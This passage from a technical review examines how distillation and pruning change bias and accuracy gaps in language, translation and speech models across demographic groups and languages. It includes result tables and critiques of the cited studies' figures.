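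| Labels used for MultiNLI | MiniLM, standard | MiniLM, hard | 40% sparsity, standard | 40% sparsity, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 |
| With the teacher's labels | 83.1 | 53.7 | 84.1 | 56.2 |
| With all teacher labels softened equally | 82.7 | 53.8 | 84.2 | 56.5 |
| With easy examples softened most | 83.7 | 57.8 | 84.2 | 58.6 |

The first two rows differ only in their labels, so comparing them isolates the labels' effect. The teacher's labels narrowed the gap between the standard and hard tests by 2.3 points for MiniLM and 1.4 for the pruned model. This is the opposite of the effect on ImageNet's worst classes, perhaps because this teacher was much better than the small models on the hard test.

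Softening the easy examples most did better still, though neither model quite reached BERT's 59.8%. Some of the advantage over equal softening may come from softer labels overall, because Du and colleagues used *d* = 0.9, a temperature of only 1.1, for every example when softening equally. On the standard test, the remedy raised MiniLM's accuracy on hard examples from 73.2% to 74.9% and lowered its accuracy on easy examples by 0.3 points.

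### What a stereotype score measures

Much of the research on bias in compressed language models uses stereotype scores, which measure the ideas a model associates with a group. Unlike accuracy gaps, these scores don't depend on whether the model's answers are correct.

A common example is the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent sentences. Researchers put gendered words and topic words into neutral templates such as "This is a ...". For each gendered sentence, they calculate its average similarity to career sentences minus its average similarity to family sentences. The score is the male average of this difference minus the female average, divided by the standard deviation of the difference across all the gendered sentences. If the male average is 0.06, the female average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04,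 the score is 1.

The score is an association divided by a standard deviation, so compression can raise it without strengthening the association. If compression makes the embeddings less varied and halves the standard deviation while the association stays the same, the score doubles.

Losing knowledge can also make a model look less biased. *DiFair* (2023) tests language models on sentences where gender should not affect their predictions and on sentences where it should, because the text makes the person's gender clear. Distillation cut the score on the second kind by more than 25% for both pairs of models tested. The paper suggests that the distilled models looked less biased because they gave gendered words lower probabilities in general, which brought the male and female probabilities closer together.

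### Why DistilBERT scores as more biased

Earlier research found that language models showed more gender bias after distillation. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, looked for the cause in DistilBERT, using 30% of its original training text. They first varied the number of layers in the student and found that students with fewer layers scored higher on SEAT, a bias test (correlation −0.82), so part of the increase seems to come from the smaller size.

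They then removed parts of the loss. DistilBERT's loss has three terms, which train it to predict hidden words, match the teacher's probabilities for those words, and align its output embeddings with the teacher's. The table gives the score for each test with the full loss, without the term for matching the teacher's probabilities, and with a remedy described below.

| Gendered words | Topics compared | Full loss | Without teacher's probabilities | Remedy |
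|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Career and family | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| Names | Maths and arts | 1.43 | 0.14 | 1.22 |
| Names | Science and arts | 1.35 | 0.65 | 1.21 |
| Pronouns | Career and family | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Pronouns | Maths and arts | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| Pronouns | Science and arts | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Average | | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Ahn and colleagues report an average bias score of 0.67 for the student trained without the teacher's probabilities, but its six scores average 0.70. They conclude that learning from the teacher's probabilities increases bias. The individual tests support this less consistently, because nearly three quarters of the drop in the average comes from one test, and two of the pronoun tests got worse without the probabilities. This student still aligned its embeddings with the teacher's, so it was not trained entirely without a teacher.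 Removing the probabilities also lowered its average on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 76.7 to 75.2.

When a word from a list of ten male and female pairs appears in the training text, the remedy blends the student's input embeddings for the two words in a random proportion and blends the teacher's scores in the same proportion. The average GLUE score stayed at 76.7. The pronoun tests improved far more than the name tests, probably because the list includes "he" and "she" but only one pair of names, Mary and John. The method evidently weakens the listed words' associations without removing the stereotype more generally.

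Stereotypes may also be hard to remove from a model. Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, could not trace gender bias to any particular layer. Some attention heads stood out only for rare classes in which one gender was much more common, and a different set stood out after they retrained the model. The heads contributed to the bias more evenly in DistilBERT than in BERT.

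None of these scores shows whether a compressed model makes more mistakes about women than about men.

### Pruning translation models

Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, pruned models that translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German. They trained a separate model for each language on text from religious magazines and gradually raised its sparsity to between 50% and 98%. Every language had 200,000 sentence pairs in the main comparison, so German had no advantage in data.

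The study measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation overlaps with a reference translation. One test set contained the most frequent sentences in the magazines, and the other was a random sample with more unusual sentences.

| Language | Frequent, unpruned | Frequent, 80% sparsity | Frequent, 98% | Random, unpruned | Random, 80% sparsity | Random, 98% |
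|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 38.6 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 18.3 |
| Igbo | 40.3 | 38.8 | 30.3 | 36.7 | 37.2 | 26.0 |
| Hausa | 37.5 | 37.5 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| German | 36.1 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 13.8 |

Ahia and colleagues conclude that high sparsity hurts performance more on unusual sentences. At 98% sparsity, the relative losses were larger on the random sentences (26% to 42%) than on the frequent ones (20% to 29%). The absolute losses were about the same, at 9 to 11 points on the random sentences and 7 to 11 points on the frequent ones.

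At 80% sparsity, a moderate level of pruning, scores on the random sentences rose by less than one point in all four languages, although Ahia and colleagues had chosen the pruning schedules based on BLEU scores.

Pruning helped most when the models had little training data and the test text came from a different source than the training text, such as software manuals, the Quran or Wikipedia. With 200,000 training sentences, models at 90% sparsity did better than unpruned ones in every language. When Ahia and colleagues trained the German model on all 1.9 million sentence pairs, the advantage disappeared.

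They attribute the gain to reduced memorisation. On the German training sentences with the rarest words, the unpruned model scored 62.0 and the pruned one 24.9. On new sentences of the same kind in the random test set, the unpruned model scored 22.4 and the pruned one 23.1. According to Feldman's theory, memorising a rare example helps when similar examples turn up later. Rare phrases from religious magazines may seldom turn up in a software manual, so memorising them would help little there.

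Human raters gave similar scores to translations from an unpruned model and one pruned to 90% sparsity. Ahia and colleagues asked them to score 500 pairs of differing translations for each language and test set, on a scale of 1 to 6. The unpruned model's largest lead was 0.14 points, for German, and the pruned model's was 0.09, for Igbo.

Pruning worked much better than building a small network, as it did for image classifiers. A small translation model with 14 million weights scored 20.4 on the random Yoruba sentences, while the pruned model, with 4.6 million, scored 27.4.

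These experiments do not show how compression would affect a single model that serves many languages. In such a model, Yoruba and German would share weights, and pruning might remove weights that matter only for Yoruba.

### Speech recognition

Pruning a large speech recognition model that serves several groups greatly widened a gap between them. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* removed half the weights from versions of Whisper and tested them on recordings of 593 people reading voice-assistant prompts. Wanda, the pruning method, deletes weights that are small or that usually receive weak signals, without retraining the model. In the largest Whisper model, the word error rate rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers. The paper expresses the gap as the extra time needed to correct a transcript, which rose from 30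 to 64 seconds per minute of speech, or from roughly 7 to 14 points in word error rate.

In the smallest model, the same pruning lowered the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates, because it raised the best-served group's error rate by a larger proportion. Across the five models, the change in this ratio increased steadily with model size, from a 56% fall in the smallest to a 58% rise in the largest. If pruning hurt minorities mainly by leaving too few weights, one would expect the opposite trend.

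The distilled versions of Whisper described earlier learned from the teacher's transcripts, and their gaps mostly narrowed while every group's error rate rose. The researchers tested only released models and had no small recogniser trained without a teacher for comparison, so they could not tell whether the teacher's transcripts or the smaller size changed the gaps.

### An income classifier inside a language-model system

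*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (September 2026), whose results by race and sex were discussed earlier, is one of the few recent papers to audit demographic groups, though the model it distills is not a language model. In its system, a language model interprets a loan officer's question, and a separate network makes the prediction from a table of personal data. The researchers distilled that 53-million-parameter network into a student with 8,546 parameters, using UCI Adult, the income data on which Lukasik and colleagues had distilled a random forest. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 84.95% to 84.50%.

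| Groups | Measure | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Equalized odds difference | 0.431 | 0.490 |
| Race | Demographic parity difference | 0.240 | 0.256 |
| Sex | Equalized odds difference | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Sex | Demographic parity difference | 0.180 | 0.176 |

The test set had 2,000 people, including 679 women and 1,321 men. The audit covered four racial groups and required a minimum of only 20 people in each. If 24% of a group of 20 are high earners, as in the whole dataset, the group has about five. One changed answer would then move its true positive rate by 20 points, more than three times the 5.9-point widening. The student's rate for Black high earners rose from 47.4% to 63.2%, which would fit a change from 9 to 12 people out of 19.

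The audit also conflicts with the paper's accuracy tables. In the audit, the true positive rate rose in all four racial groups, but in the tables the overall rate fell from 61.2% to 59.5%, or about eight fewer true positives. The audit left out too few people to explain the discrepancy, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the student model.

The researchers also trained the same small network on one-hot labels, and found that its AUC was 2.1 points higher with the teacher's labels. They did not report fairness for the version trained on one-hot labels, so their results cannot separate the effect of the network's capacity from the effect of the teacher's labels. They used a single random seed for training.

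### Large language models across languages and groups

Recent research on distilling large language models mostly compares teachers with one another, or students with one another. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) compared ten models as sources of training data in six languages. Neither a teacher's size nor its scores on multilingual benchmarks significantly predicted how effective it was as a teacher, much as a robust image classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of its students. Good teachers produced varied, high-quality answers.

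The student's design matters too. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) distilled models into students that mix two kinds of attention layer, and compared different layer orders on multilingual data. All the alternatives did better than the usual order and learned up to 2.5 times as fast.

A student can also do better than its teacher in languages that the teacher handles poorly. *Distilling Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2025) started with a teacher that matches images to text, mainly in English, and distilled it into students that could already represent several languages. With multilingual training data, every student substantially outperformed the teacher at finding images from text in many languages. A teacher's poor performance on a group therefore need not carry over to a student that has other sources of information about that group.

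In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue that a student can match its teacher's perplexity, an average measure of how well it predicts text, and still be less truthful. They suggest that the training text contains few relevant examples and that a small student favors common patterns, which is similar to the explanations for rare classes. Their experiments test a repair method, not these causes, and they do not break down the results by language or group.

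Few studies of large language models seem to report accuracy by language, dialect or demographic group for the teacher, the distilled student and a model of the student's size trained without the teacher. Du and colleagues had all three models, but they grouped examples by difficulty, and BERT is tiny by current standards. It is therefore unclear whether distilling a large language model usually widens the gap between, for example, English and Yoruba, or how much of any widening comes from the teacher's text. A small model trained on the same amount of human-written text in each language would provide the missing baseline.
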